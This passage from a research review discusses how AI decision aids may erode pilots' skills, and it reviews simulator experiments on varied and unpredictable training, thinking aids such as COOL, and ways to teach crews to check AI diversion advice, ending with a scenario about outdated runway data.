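GPT Tutor gives better evidence that design matters, because the researchers assigned it at random. Its hints resemble process support in a cockpit. The tool prevented the harm but did not improve exam scores, even though students who had it did more than twice as well in practice sessions. Its better results could come from the hints, the teachers' solutions or both.

### How much unaided skill to keep

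In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) treat how much skill people need in reserve to check a machine as a mathematical problem. They define "verification capacity" as the ability to detect a particular error without the usual automated checker, and argue that a better checker can lead an organisation to keep less of this capacity.

While a good checker is working, it catches most errors, so extra human skill prevents only a few more. An organisation that weighs the cost of practice against the errors it prevents will therefore pay for less practice as the checker improves. In the paper's simulation, an organisation with a weak checker catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. An organisation with a strong checker catches 99.3% while it works but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the organisation has stopped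 routine practice altogether. It stops even though it bears the full cost of every missed error. These figures come from assumed values, not real workplaces, and the argument doesn't hold for tools that make human expertise more valuable.

The paper also shows how to calculate the reserve. The organisation first chooses the share of errors that people must catch unaided and the share of false alarms it will accept. A standard formula combines the two into one measure of sensitivity:

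d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of false alarms)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Catching 90% of errors with 5% false alarms requires a d′ of 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.93. The model measures skill as the square of d′, minus the baseline that people without the special training would achieve. The square is 8.56 and the baseline in the simulation is 0.25, so the required skill, K, is 8.31.

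The organisation must then allow for skill that fades before new training takes effect:

starting skill ≥ K ÷ q^(L−1)

In this formula, q is the share of skill that survives each period, and L is the number of periods before new training begins to help. If people lose 10% of their skill per period and training takes four periods to begin helping, they need to start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37, times the minimum skill. Retraining people after the checker fails does not help with the decisions they must make before the training takes effect.

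None of this shows how many hours pilots need to practice. To estimate that, an airline would have to test pilots repeatedly without the AI and record their practice, so that it could measure how fast the skill fades and how much each session restores. The calculation would also need adapting, because a crew cannot wait for training during an emergency. It would have to cover the gap between practice sessions, since pilots would need to leave each session with enough skill to last until the next.

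The reserve formula covers cases where the kind of error is specified and people know the checker has failed. It could help an airline set a standard for spotting a bad diversion recommendation, but it would be much harder to apply to adaptive expertise because nobody can specify the problems in advance.

### Would pilots fare the same?

Unlike the students and programmers, pilots return regularly to the simulator, where an instructor can notice and correct a weakness. But this protects only the skills that the sessions cover. Nearly all the Boeing 747 pilots in Casner's study made navigation errors despite regular checks.

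Strict procedures can make pilots check the fuel or the weather whatever the AI recommends, which would keep them practising some of their reasoning, but procedures protect less in situations they don't cover. A second pilot can also question a poor recommendation, but both pilots see the same screen and may have grown used to the same tool. The second pilot adds less protection than it seems if neither has compared airports without the AI for a year.

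Pilots are hard to compare with the doctors because emergencies are rare. A doctor looks for polyps in every examination, while a pilot may go years without an emergency diversion. An AI tool would therefore take away little real practice in emergencies. The greater risk is that it takes over the everyday work of weighing weather, fuel and alternatives, which gives pilots the knowledge they draw on in an emergency.

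Doctors and pilots often get little feedback on their judgment. A doctor who misses a polyp usually sees no sign of it, and a crew that lands safely at one airport doesn't find out whether another would have been better. Programmers, by contrast, see an error message when their code fails, and those working without AI seem to have learned from it. Pilots who let a tool make this choice of airport could get worse at making it themselves, without any incident to warn them.

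The colonoscopy studies may be most relevant to AI tools that search camera images for runways or other aircraft, since finding polyps is also a visual task. They are less relevant to diagnosing a fault or making a plan, so the studies of conventional automation remain the better guide to skill loss in experienced pilots.

The experiments on learners carry over to pilots more readily, because they tested reasoning and problem-solving and found a similar effect in two very different groups. They give airlines and flight schools reason to be careful about letting new pilots use AI recommendations before learning to make the decisions themselves. The same caution may apply to a captain with thousands of hours who is moving to an unfamiliar aircraft, much like Shen and Tamkin's experienced programmers working with a new library.

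## Training with unpredictable and varied events

Airlines often teach emergency responses through announced drills. The instructor says which failure is coming, the pilots respond, and they repeat the exercise until it goes smoothly. Regulations encourage this format because they require standardised scenarios for the checks that pilots must pass on each type of aircraft, and airlines can standardise the training for those checks too. The resulting skill may be brittle, meaning that it breaks down quickly outside the conditions the pilots practised. Casner, Geven and Williams found that pilots who had handled the standard drills perfectly struggled with the same emergencies in unfamiliar forms.

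Pilots do not have to recognise the emergency in an announced drill, as Geven pointed out, nor do they have to choose a response. Exact repetition also hides which features of the situation matter. If the right engine always fails, at the same speed and in the same wind, the pilot may learn to press the left rudder pedal at lift-off without learning how speed and power affect the amount of rudder needed.

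Instructors can change such drills in three ways. They can run them without telling pilots what will happen, so that pilots practise noticing and identifying the problem. They can vary details such as the wind or the side of the failure, so that only the underlying principle stays the same between runs. They can also mix different types of problem, so that pilots have to choose a response each time instead of repeating the last one. Mathematics teachers use mixed exercises for the same reason, to test whether pupils know when to use a formula as well as how to apply it.

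### An experiment with unequal engine power

Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues tested all three changes together on 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator at Delft University of Technology. The pilots flew a simulated Piper Seneca, a light propeller aircraft with two engines, and practised handling asymmetric thrust, in which one engine pushes harder than the other. This swings the nose towards the weaker engine. It also rolls the aircraft that way, because the stronger engine's propeller blows more air over the wing behind it, which adds lift on that side. Pilots correct the swing mainly with the rudder, on the tail, and the roll with the ailerons, on the wings.

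The rudder and ailerons work by deflecting air, so they lose force as the aircraft slows down, while the uneven thrust from the engines remains. In the simulated Seneca with one engine working, the uneven thrust overpowers the controls below about 80 knots. A pilot who is too slow would normally add power, but here more power from the good engine makes the aircraft roll harder. A pilot who understands this can keep the speed up during the landing, or descend steeply with little power. Reducing power on the good engine also helps because it makes the thrust more even. If the rudder fails, the pilot can steer by setting the engines to different power levels.

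Each pilot flew 14 practice runs in about 30 minutes. Ten runs had an engine failure, during either a take-off or a low pass over a runway, and four had a rudder failure. The predictable group heard beforehand what would fail and how to respond. They practised each exercise in a single block, with few changes between runs. The varied group switched exercises after every two runs. Before the first run of each pair, they heard only that something would fail, and the researchers explained the problem and the response afterwards. The timing, the wind and the side of the failure changed between runs, and some runs had turbulence or poor visibility.

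In the main test, the pilots took off from a different airport. The right engine gradually lost more than half its power during the take-off. The left engine then faltered for three seconds, and the researchers told the pilots that both engines were unreliable but still usable. As the pilots turned to fly parallel to the runway, the rudder lost most of its effect. They had practised with a failed engine and a failed rudder separately, but nobody had shown them how to land with both problems at the same time.

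| Result of the main test | Varied practice (10 pilots) | Predictable practice (10 pilots) |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 | 2 |
| Landed somewhere else | 1 | 4 |
| Lost control in flight | 0 | 4 |
| Average power on the good engine when the aircraft slowed to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the last part of the flight with the engines set to counter the imbalance | 46% | 18% |

Every pilot who missed the runway had lost roll control at some point. Three pilots in the predictable group responded by adding power, which made the problem worse. The varied group did not name the failures significantly faster, but they found the events easier to understand and less surprising. Their advantage seems to have come from knowing how the failures would affect the landing.

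The pilots had also faced an unrelated surprise just before the main test. Starting at liftoff, the airspeed display fell one knot further below the true speed every second. They could discover the fault by comparing the display with the aircraft's pitch, rate of climb or response to the controls. The varied group took an average of 118 seconds to identify it and the predictable group 136 seconds, but this difference was not statistically significant. The groups also did not differ significantly in how surprised they were or how well they felt they understood the problem.

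With only nine usable times per group, this test could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives no evidence that varied practice made the pilots better at handling surprises in general. The practice did help them apply a principle they had learned to a new combination of failures. *Startle and Surprise Intervention Training*, a later Delft thesis, treats how to train pilots for unrelated surprises as an open question. An airline therefore cannot expect a few surprising sessions to prepare crews for everything. It has to decide which principles its crews most need to understand, such as how the fuel system works or how speed and height trade off, and vary the practice on each.

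The 70-point difference in successful landings has a 95% confidence interval of about 27 to 86 points by a standard calculation, so the effect is probably large but its size is uncertain. The researchers moved three pilots into the predictable group to balance experience, so the assignment was not fully random. The pilots were largely unfamiliar with the Seneca, so they may have had more to learn from half an hour of practice than they would have in their own aircraft. They took the tests straight afterwards, so it is unknown whether the benefit would last until the next training session or a real emergency years later. The varied group received all three changes at once, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

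### Learning from mistakes

Three pilots in the varied group lost roll control during practice, which may have taught them what to avoid in the test. The difference between the groups remains significant without these three pilots. Hatano and Inagaki expected adaptive expertise to grow where mistakes do little harm, and a simulator is one of the few places where pilots can safely make serious mistakes.

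In some training, instructors let people explore a task and encourage them to make errors. Keith and Frese combined 24 studies of such training in 2008 and found a positive average effect. But another experiment in the Delft simulator showed that the benefit depends on how much help trainees get. The participants were 45 Dutch pilots who were qualified to fly on instruments but not to fly airliners. They spent two hours learning to use a light aircraft's autopilot and dealing with failures that affected it. They tried to handle each failure twice, and everyone knew the solution before the second attempt. The pilots were in three groups, which differed only in the first attempt.

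| Group (15 pilots each) | Help with the first attempt at each failure | Test failures diagnosed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Guided exploration | Two hints during the exercise | 74% |
| Unguided exploration | None until afterwards | 51% |
| No exploration | The problem and its solution in advance | 49% |

The first hint narrowed down the possible causes, and the second narrowed down the possible solutions. For instance, the instructor might ask how the pilot could find the aircraft's current heading, and later point to the other screen. Without hints, pilots may have searched too widely to discover the principle they were supposed to learn.

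Four of the six test failures were new to the pilots, and the guided group's advantage was about as large on these as on the two they had practised. All three groups scored about the same on a multiple-choice test, so the guided group had not simply memorised more facts about the autopilot. Although the guided group diagnosed failures better, the groups did not differ significantly in how many problems they solved in the time allowed, and the guided group was not significantly faster than the pilots who had received the solutions in advance. The experiment used conventional automation, and its participants had less experience with automation than airline pilots. Like the Landman experiment, it tested them straight after practice.

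Pilots may be less willing to explore when performing poorly has consequences. *Determining the Effects of Performance Pressure on Learning During Recurrent Pilot Training* (Sepulcri, 2024) tested this with 17 pilots who held airline licences. They learned a similar autopilot, and about half received prompts meant to put them under pressure. The prompts made them more anxious but had no significant effect on how much they explored or how well they did in the test. The groups, of eight and nine pilots, were too small to show that pressure is harmless. The results also varied widely, and Sepulcri suggests repeating the experiment with more guidance and more tightly controlled scenarios.

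### What the FAA-sponsored reports recommend

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funded a project, led by the University of Central Florida, on training airline pilots for unexpected events. In the first of its three reports, *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) reviewed the research and found no validated programme for increasing pilots' resilience and no validated way to measure it. Resilience here means the ability to adapt when events go beyond what pilots have prepared for. The Landman experiment does not contradict these findings, because it tested half an hour of practice on one principle, not a whole programme.

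Hancock and colleagues recommend scenarios that make pilots think critically and connect new problems to their past experience. These scenarios could start at a novice's level and get harder as pilots gain experience. Flight hours alone may not be enough, since in one study they describe, some pilots with relatively few hours used earlier experiences to manage an unexpected event, while some with more hours did not. The researchers also suggest that crews train together, because a crew's ability to adapt depends partly on how well its members communicate.

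For the second report, *Air Carrier Training Recommendations to Address Limitations of Pilot Procedures* (2022), Cruit, Kochan and colleagues interviewed 50 airline pilots. Most had received some training in handling unexpected events, though some said it lacked surprise. They wanted more simulator sessions with surprising events. The pilots said that when no procedure fitted, they adapted one they knew or relied on their knowledge of the aircraft and their past experience. One had recognised that smoke came from an electrical fire because of earlier experience with such a fire.

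The interviews show what pilots want and believe, but not how they perform. Participants rated their own abilities highly and generally thought that pilots handled unexpected events well. Cruit and colleagues concluded that they had too little evidence to recommend any particular training method for testing. The third report, *Human-in-the-Loop Method to Test the Effectiveness of Training Pilot Responses* (2022), explains how researchers could choose scenarios, run simulator experiments and assess performance. Airlines therefore still lack a tested programme to adopt.

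### What unpredictable training costs

Pilots learn more slowly at first when they have to work out the problem themselves. In the Landman experiment, the varied group took longer to identify failures during practice. An instructor who judged training by how smoothly practice went would probably choose the predictable method, and might not find out until much later that it had prepared pilots less well.

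Beginners may also struggle if the surprises are too urgent. Peng, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Unexpected Event Urgency and Flight Scenario Familiarity*, ran two simulator experiments with trainee pilots, 27 in a single-engine aircraft and 25 in a less familiar twin. Urgent unexpected events made them fly worse and feel more anxious. In the twin, less urgent events had little effect and sometimes improved the trainees' focus. Once trainees have learned the basic skills, flight schools could therefore start with problems that leave time to think. The experiments did not test such a sequence, though. Each aircraft was also used in a separate experiment, so familiarity may not be the only reason the results differed.

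Unpredictable practice need not take more simulator time, which is expensive. Both groups in the Landman experiment flew for about the same time, and van Oorschot's thesis on the experiment, *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance* (2017), describes the effect on the training as minimal. EASA's *Startle and Surprise Effect Management* reports that airlines could teach a technique for recovering from startle and surprise in their existing recurrent sessions. Classroom lessons combined with simulator coaching worked significantly better than classroom lessons alone, so airlines may not be able to save money by leaving out the simulator.

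Maneerat Tianchai of the University of Southern Queensland makes a similar case in *Training Pilots to Think Beyond the Checklist*, an interview published by Halldale, which covers the training industry. She says instructors can build resilience into existing programmes without more simulator hours. Her research found that experienced airline pilots were more flexible in their thinking than aviation students, but this comparison cannot show that training made the difference, because airlines may select flexible people or less flexible students may leave. Even if simulator hours stay the same, airlines have to pay people to write new scenarios and prepare instructors to run them.

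Unpredictable events also make grading harder. In a standard drill, an instructor can check whether the pilot held the right speed and followed the right steps, but an unfamiliar problem may have several good solutions. One crew may also face a harder version than another. Hancock and colleagues describe one attempt to measure resilience by watching 17 business-jet crews in training and counting six kinds of behaviour. The observers recorded 208 examples, mostly of monitoring the aircraft and responding to events. They could not interview the crews afterwards, so they had little chance to find out what past experience the crews had drawn on. It is also hard to judge from a count whether a response was wise.

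Instructors could also measure how long a crew takes to notice a problem, think of a solution and carry it out. This gives them something definite to record, but it could reward a crew for rushing when they had time to think. The Qantas 32 crew took their time over the failure messages, and they would have lost marks for that if graded on speed alone.

In the autopilot experiment, the researchers told pilots to keep using as much of the automation as still worked, which gave a clear measure of success. They acknowledged that this might not be the best choice in a real flight. An airline that used the same rule to make training easier to score could teach crews to keep using automation when they should be flying by hand.

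Instructors call this negative training, and it can also result from how an exercise begins. In *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, Landman, Mol and colleagues (2023) examined the concern that pilots who deliberately fly past the stall warning to experience a full stall may get used to ignoring the warning. As an alternative, the researchers had pilots take over a simulator that was paused after the situation had developed, and recover as soon as it restarted.

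A scenario can also damage pilots' confidence if it is too hard or the feedback is poor. Halldale's *Preparing Pilots for Pressure* (2026) describes a training conference where Stefan Dudda of Etihad Aviation Training was due to demonstrate how scenarios and feedback can build or undermine confidence. Instructors should at least make sure the crew knows enough to solve the problem, and explain afterwards what the crew could have noticed.

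### How evidence-based training makes room for surprise

Evidence-based training (EBT) is recurrent airline training in which crews practise situations chosen using evidence such as accident reports and flight data. In traditional recurrent training, crews repeat a fixed list of manoeuvres. EBT instructors grade competencies such as problem-solving, teamwork and manual flying. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, published a manual on EBT in 2013.

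EBT usually begins with an evaluation, in which the crew deals with some problems on a realistic flight while the instructor looks for weaknesses. The crew then practises manoeuvres that call for routine expertise, such as handling an engine failure on take-off. The rest of the training uses scenarios, which last longer and give the instructor more freedom to coach. Unpredictable events fit best in these scenarios, because the crew can learn from mistakes without the whole session becoming a test.

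EBT also makes it easier to vary malfunctions in training. It groups them by the demands they place on a crew, such as how quickly the crew must act and how much control or instrument information it loses. One malfunction can stand in for others in the same group, so an airline can change the malfunction between sessions and still cover the same demands.

The most frightening events are not necessarily the best for practising sensemaking. The 2026 study *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* used rare, unfamiliar or puzzling events to cause surprise, and sudden, loud or immediately threatening ones to cause startle. The researchers expected it to be difficult to surprise enough of the pilots. A bang in the simulator may make a crew jump but leave them with little to work out. A slow loss of engine power followed by a second fault,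 as in the Landman test, gives them more to explain and forces them to rethink the landing.

EBT allows such training but does not guarantee it. According to Halldale, Michael Varney, who helped design EBT while at Airbus, argues that many programmes have drifted towards assessing pilots when they should be developing them. Varney now runs a training consultancy and was presenting his own framework, so he has an interest in finding fault with existing programmes. But his concern is plausible, because a grade is easier to document than an improvement in how a pilot thinks.

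Heavy grading also gives crews a reason to find out what is coming. If an airline runs the same scenario for several months, the first crews can describe it to the rest. A crew that has heard about the false airspeed readings doesn't have to discover them, because it knows what to expect, as the predictable group did. It may also earn better grades, which could lead the airline to think its training is working. None of the experiments described here measured how much such leaks matter.

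Asking crews not to discuss scenarios is unlikely to be enough when a bad result can mean extra training. Airlines can do more by preparing several versions of each scenario and letting instructors change the airport, the timing or the failure itself. Crews might still hear that the session deals with unreliable instruments, but they would have to work out which one was wrong and what to do about it. But grades are harder to compare when the versions differ more, so airlines may have to grade these scenarios less strictly or use them only for learning. Advance knowledge will also be a problem in scenarios where an AI tool gives wrong advice, since a crew that knows the advice will be wrong has no need to question it.

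## Teaching pilots to question their own picture and the AI's advice

Unpredictable scenarios give pilots a reason to think but don't teach them how. Some trainers therefore teach thinking directly, either as a short list of steps to follow under pressure or as a habit of looking for evidence against one's own explanation. Researchers developed both methods without AI in mind and tested them on pilots and military officers who had no machine advising them. Training to judge AI advice is newer and has much less evidence to support it.

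### Step-by-step aids

FOR-DEC, the decision model behind the Kairós tool, is meant to keep a crew from jumping from the first fact to the first option. In the earlier fuel leak example, the crew would establish what the gauges show (facts), list the airports within reach (options), and weigh the nearest against the one with the longest runway (risks and benefits). They would then choose one (decide), turn towards it (execute), and watch whether the fuel falls at the expected rate (check). If it didn't, they would go back to the facts.

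Aids of this kind are weakest at the beginning. Mohrmann (2026) argues in *Solving the brittleness problem* that they still depend on the crew to recognise the failure, so they help less when the situation is unlike anything the crew knows. A crew that accepts "uneven tanks" as a fact can follow all six steps in order and still open the valve that drains the other tank.

A pilot who has just had a fright may also be in no state to diagnose anything. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, tested a procedure called COOL, which delays the diagnosis until the third of four steps:

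1. Calm down. Take a deep breath, sit upright, relax the shoulders and hands, and notice how hard you are pushing on the controls.
2. Observe. Call out the pitch, speed, bank, altitude and rate of climb, and say what the aircraft is doing, without trying to explain it yet.
3. Outline. Consider what makes sense and what doesn't, and form a diagnosis. If the cause is unclear, describe the behaviour, such as a problem controlling the pitch.
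4. Lead. Make a plan and carry it out. The plan can include trying the controls to learn more.

Twenty-four airline pilots flew alone in the Delft simulator, again set up as a Piper Seneca. All heard a ten-minute talk on startle and surprise and flew five practice scenarios. Twelve also learned COOL and practised it, with the steps on a note attached to the control column. The pilots then faced four emergencies: a wing flap that failed to extend on one side, cargo that slid towards the tail during take-off, a false stall warning after a bird strike, and an airspeed display that read further and further below the true speed. The table shows the average share of the researchers' criteria that each group met.

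| What the researchers scored | With COOL (12 pilots) | Without COOL (12 pilots) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate flying, such as stopping a roll or keeping up speed | 55% | 78% |
| Diagnosing the fault | 50% | 50% |
| Later decisions, such as using less flap or allowing a longer final approach | 60% | 34% |

COOL improved the pilots' decisions but made their immediate flying worse, and both differences were statistically significant. When the flap stuck, all 12 pilots without the procedure stopped the roll in time, compared with eight of those who had it. When the cargo slid back, ten pilots with COOL let the nose rise too far. Of the eight with voice recordings, five had begun calling out instrument readings before they recovered, although they had all agreed beforehand that flying the aircraft came first.

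The experiment may exaggerate this problem, because the pilots had just learned the procedure and were trying it out while researchers listened. Even so, a procedure for thinking clearly can do harm if pilots start it too soon. Landman and colleagues suggest adding "fly" as the first step and having pilots practise recognising when to begin. Some participants suggested that in a two-pilot crew, only the pilot who is not flying should call out the readings.

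A pilot can make a better plan without finding the cause of the problem. Nobody in either group worked out that the cargo had moved, yet 5 of the 11 pilots scored in the COOL group flew higher than the standard height to give themselves more room, compared with 1 of 11 in the other group. To do this, they only needed to know that the nose tended to rise. It is unclear which step of COOL helped. Pilots considered the first two steps, calming down and observing, the core of the procedure, but those who used it did not report less anxiety, so observing may have mattered more.

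### Looking for what does not fit

COOL tells pilots to consider what doesn't make sense, but gives them little help in doing so. A more detailed method comes from research on naval officers who had to decide whether an approaching aircraft was about to attack. Experienced officers often found that no explanation fitted all the evidence, and had developed ways of dealing with this. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, describe a course based on those habits. Trainees learn to:

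1. State the current explanation as a story, including what should already have happened and what should happen next if it is true.
2. List whatever conflicts with the story.
3. Work out what they would have to assume to save the story, and judge whether those assumptions are believable.
4. Build another story if too many of them are far-fetched, and prepare for the possibility that the current one is wrong.

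In one incident, an unidentified aircraft flew towards a US ship in the Gulf of Sidra, did not answer the radio, and then began to circle. One officer suspected an attack, but he had to assume that the aircraft's radar had broken to explain why it was circling with no detectable radar signal. The captain thought that the aircraft was friendly, which required assuming that its radio had broken and that its pilot had flown the recognition pattern badly. He found this easier to believe because an attacker without radar was unlikely to circle in plain view. He was right, but he had kept the ship's weapons ready in case he was wrong.

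The course uses an exercise to expose hidden assumptions, which are hard to find by asking people how sure they are. Trainees imagine that an infallible crystal ball shows their conclusion is wrong even though the evidence is real, and they must explain how this could be. The instructor then says the crystal ball has ruled out that explanation too, and they have to find another. A crew that believes its fuel is merely unbalanced between the tanks might suggest a faulty gauge, and then a leak, which they can test for using the fuel figures.

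The course teaches officers to act at once unless the delay is an acceptable risk, a mistake would be serious, and the situation is unusual or puzzling. For a crew that hears a ground proximity warning, delay is too dangerous. The fuel crew meets all three conditions. They could lose the fuel in the other tank by opening the valve, while a short check adds little risk. Experienced officers also estimated the available time more carefully than beginners, who tended to take the enemy's weapon range from the manual. Pilots can similarly calculate how long the fuel will last at the present rate of loss.

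Cohen and colleagues tested the course twice. In the first test, 40 officers had 90 minutes of training, and 20 others spent the time on unrelated activities. The trained officers identified 52% more conflicting evidence, an average of 1.4 items per question compared with 0.9. In the second test, 35 officers had two longer training sessions and afterwards found 58% more conflicting evidence than before. Their judgements improved less consistently. In each test, trained officers agreed with an expert more often in only one of the two scenarios. In that scenario in the first test, 77% of the trained officers agreed with the expert, compared with 43% of the others.

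The expert had designed the scenarios, so agreement with him is an imperfect measure of accuracy. The written questions also prompted officers to look for conflicting evidence, so the tests do not show whether they would look unprompted. The second test had no comparison group, and some of the improvement may have come from practice in the simulator.

An earlier test with Army officers, described in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment* (Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, 1996), gave weaker support. It compared 29 trained officers with only eight others. The groups did not differ significantly in the number or overall quality of their arguments, though the trained officers made fewer statements that neither supported nor opposed the assessment. The training seemed to keep officers from giving up an explanation too readily on some problems and from holding on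 to one too long on others.

None of these officers had to fly an aircraft while they reasoned, and they were mostly judging an enemy's intentions rather than diagnosing a machine. The 1998 chapter mentions a version for users of a helicopter decision aid and early work with airline pilots, but gives no results for either. The method is promising for pilots, particularly when they have a few minutes to think, but these tests do not show that it works in a cockpit.

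Airlines could teach critical thinking in crew resource management, the mandatory training in communication, teamwork and decision-making. *Whither CRM?* (Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2026) reports that trainees generally like this training and say it improves their attitudes and behaviour, but that two large reviews could not establish whether it made organisations safer. The paper also describes complaints that the training has often shrunk to passive lectures or e-learning. Pilots who learned critical thinking from slides might be able to recite the steps without using them. The officers in the second Navy test instead practised in simulated scenarios while an instructor gave them hints.

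### Training for ambiguous situations

Mohrmann (2026), in *Why we need more showers in the aircraft*, wants crews to assume that a situation may be hard to explain until they find that it is simple. They would still use checklists, but partly to find out what is wrong. A checklist that has no effect suggests that the fault is not the one the crew had in mind.

Pilots who depart from a checklist also need to question their own assumptions, as the 2014 crash of AirAsia Flight 8501 shows. The system that limits rudder movement on the Airbus A320 failed four times, and the prescribed reset did not solve the problem. After the fourth failure, the captain reset two flight computers using their circuit breakers. According to Mohrmann, the investigators suspected that he was copying a fix that maintenance staff had used on the ground. The crew then had to fly by hand, and the aircraft rolled without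 their noticing, stalled and crashed. The captain had adapted, but he apparently did not question whether a fix that worked on the ground would be safe in the air.

Mohrmann recommends different training for new and experienced pilots. New pilots would learn to regulate their emotions, direct their attention and analyse a problem step by step, with aids such as FOR-DEC. Experienced pilots would also learn to use intuition when analysis cannot show which option is best, and would practise on scenarios too strange to occur in real life. Mohrmann bases these recommendations largely on brain studies and research on other groups, such as doctors and chess players.

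The advice about intuition needs caution because intuition draws on experience of similar cases, and airline pilots meet few ambiguous emergencies. The captain of West Caribbean Flight 708 seems to have concluded at once that an engine had failed, and he was wrong. It would be safer to treat an intuition as one more explanation to test. Mohrmann suggests a similar approach, in which one pilot analyses the problem while the other offers more intuitive explanations, but has not tested it.

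Mohrmann does report one trial, at a cargo airline in 2018. Half the pilots had two months of mindfulness training, which uses meditation to practise controlling attention and noticing emotions. The researchers planned to test 30 crews in a simulator, but so many pilots dropped out that only nine crews finished, five with the training and four without. The trained crews did better around a simulated lightning strike, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. No other difference in performance was significant. The trial therefore provides little evidence about mindfulness, and it did not test the wider proposals.

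Its scoring method could be useful elsewhere. An examiner who did not know which crews had received the training marked whether each crew showed 53 desirable behaviours, and then asked the crews about their reasoning. Crews can therefore get credit for good thinking even when they choose different solutions.

### Learning to judge AI advice

When a tool recommends an airport, pilots have to question the information behind the recommendation as well as their own picture of the situation. Skitka's experiment suggests that a general warning that the tool can be wrong is unlikely to help much. Pilots need to know which data the tool uses, how old the data can be, what it leaves out and where it has failed in tests. They also have to remember this at the right moment, which most of the pilots who saw recommendations in the Hamburg scenario did not do. Training could link each weakness to a cue,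 so that when pilots hear an airport has closed, they remember to ask where other aircraft are going.

Airlines could teach these weaknesses in writing or through practice. AI developers often describe a system in a model card, a short document about how it works and its limits. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches with 60 university students and staff, none of whom were pilots. In a computer game, each participant flew one aircraft and gave orders to another, which a simple rule-based program controlled. The pair had to find targets and identify hostile weapons without losing either aircraft. Twenty people read a six-page card about the program, 20 had a practice round with it, and 20 received only basic instructions.

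One of the most useful facts was that the program's aircraft could survive more damage. People who had read the card or practised were quicker to give it the dangerous work, while those who had done neither began to do so in later rounds. Average scores were almost the same, at 1,287 points with the card, 1,295 with practice and 1,275 with neither. Many who read the card left all the dangerous work to the program, which protected their own aircraft but prevented them from getting the highest scores. Those who had practised were more willing to let the program set its own priorities, but reported understanding its inner workings less well.

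Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured practice and free exploration. The combination is sensible, but they did not test it. The program in their experiment also carried out tasks rather than giving advice, so the results cannot show whether either kind of preparation helps people reject a wrong recommendation.

Pilots could also practise naming the airport they expect the tool to rank first, and giving a reason, before they look at its answer. This takes a few seconds, gets them reasoning forward from the facts, and makes a surprising answer stand out. It works less well when the pilot and the tool share a blind spot. Hanover was the usual alternate for Hamburg, so a pilot might have expected it for the same reason the tool ranked it first.

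Pilots should then check the advice against data from a different source, because two screens that agree may both be using the same outdated database. A controller, an airport's weather broadcast or a look out of the window is more likely to reveal the error.

Ziakkas and colleagues propose teaching crews to voice their uncertainty, describe how the AI's output differs from what they expected, and follow a structured method for accepting or challenging it. Instructors would treat confusion as something a crew can notice and manage rather than as a personal failing. Some scenarios would include ambiguous AI behaviour with no clear right answer. These proposals fit the evidence on how advice changes reasoning, but they are untested.

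Sarikaya, Ziakkas and Altunok (2026) list similar behaviours in *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Aviation Industry*, drawing on documents and interviews at Turkish Airlines. A good user questions the recommendation, compares it with the circumstances, states any disagreement clearly and steps in when necessary. The AI systems help staff with dispatch, crew schedules, maintenance and safety analysis, so the findings do not come from AI advice in a cockpit. The paper reports no measurements of whether training improved decisions.

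### A simulator session with outdated runway data

An instructor could combine these methods in a single session. Suppose a two-pilot crew has a tool that ranks diversion airports and updates its runway data every evening. This morning, Airport A closed 700 metres of its 2,600-metre runway for repairs, so the tool still shows 2,600 metres when only 1,900 are available.

During cruise, a hydraulic fault weakens the brakes, and the crew calculates that the aircraft now needs 2,150 metres to land. Later, another aircraft gets stuck on the only runway at the destination. The tool recommends Airport A, which is 14 minutes away in calm weather. Airport B is 22 minutes away and has a 3,000-metre runway and a gusty crosswind within limits. The aircraft has 40 minutes of fuel above its final reserve. The crew can therefore hold for up to 18 minutes while deciding and still reach Airport B, and checking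 a runway length takes one or two minutes.

The crew's landing calculator uses the same database as the tool, so it will confirm that the aircraft can stop at Airport A. That result checks the tool's arithmetic but not the runway length. The instructor looks for the following behaviours.

| Moment | Cue available to the crew | Behaviour to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Before departure | A notice about the repairs, among many others in the flight papers | Mentions the shorter runway when discussing possible diversions |
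| Hydraulic fault | Warning message and checklist | One pilot flies while the other runs the checklist; they agree that they need a longer runway |
| Destination closes | Call from the controller | Works out how long the fuel allows for a decision; each pilot names an airport and a reason before opening the tool |
| Tool recommends A | A small label showing that the runway data date from yesterday | Compares the answer with what they expected; asks what would make it wrong |
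| Calculator agrees | Same runway length on both screens | Asks where the figure comes from; checks the notice or calls the controller |
| Controller gives 1,900 metres | Conflict with the tool | Says aloud that the tool is wrong about A; checks B's runway too before turning towards it |
| On the way to B | Wind reports and fuel readings | Keeps checking the plan and agrees what would change it |

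If the crew heads for Airport A without noticing the problem, the controller there tells them the runway length on first contact. Airport B is 15 minutes further on. A crew that decided within ten minutes can still reach Airport B without using the final reserve, so the instructor can let them discover the mistake and recover from it. The controller would have to tell a slower crew the runway length earlier.

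The choice of airport is a poor measure of how well the crew reasoned. A captain who simply dislikes Airport A might go to B and never notice the old data, while another crew might find the error late but handle it well. After the flight, the instructor could ask:

- What did you expect the tool to recommend, and why?
- What did you already know about the runway at Airport A?
- When the calculator agreed with the tool, what did you take that to mean?
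- If someone had told you then that Airport A was unsuitable, what would you have suspected first?
- How much time did you have to check, and how did you work it out?
- Which parts of the tool's advice were right and useful?
- When would you accept its advice with less checking?

The fourth question applies the crystal ball method to the tool's advice. The instructor should ask these questions before explaining what went wrong, because once crews know the answer, they can easily say they had doubts.

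### Why sessions also need correct advice

If the AI tool is wrong in every simulator session, crews will learn to reject its advice. They will look skilled there without being able to tell good advice from bad. On a real flight, that habit could waste fuel or lead them away from the best airport. Sarikaya and colleagues warn that some staff may dismiss useful AI advice too early, while others treat it as what the airline wants.

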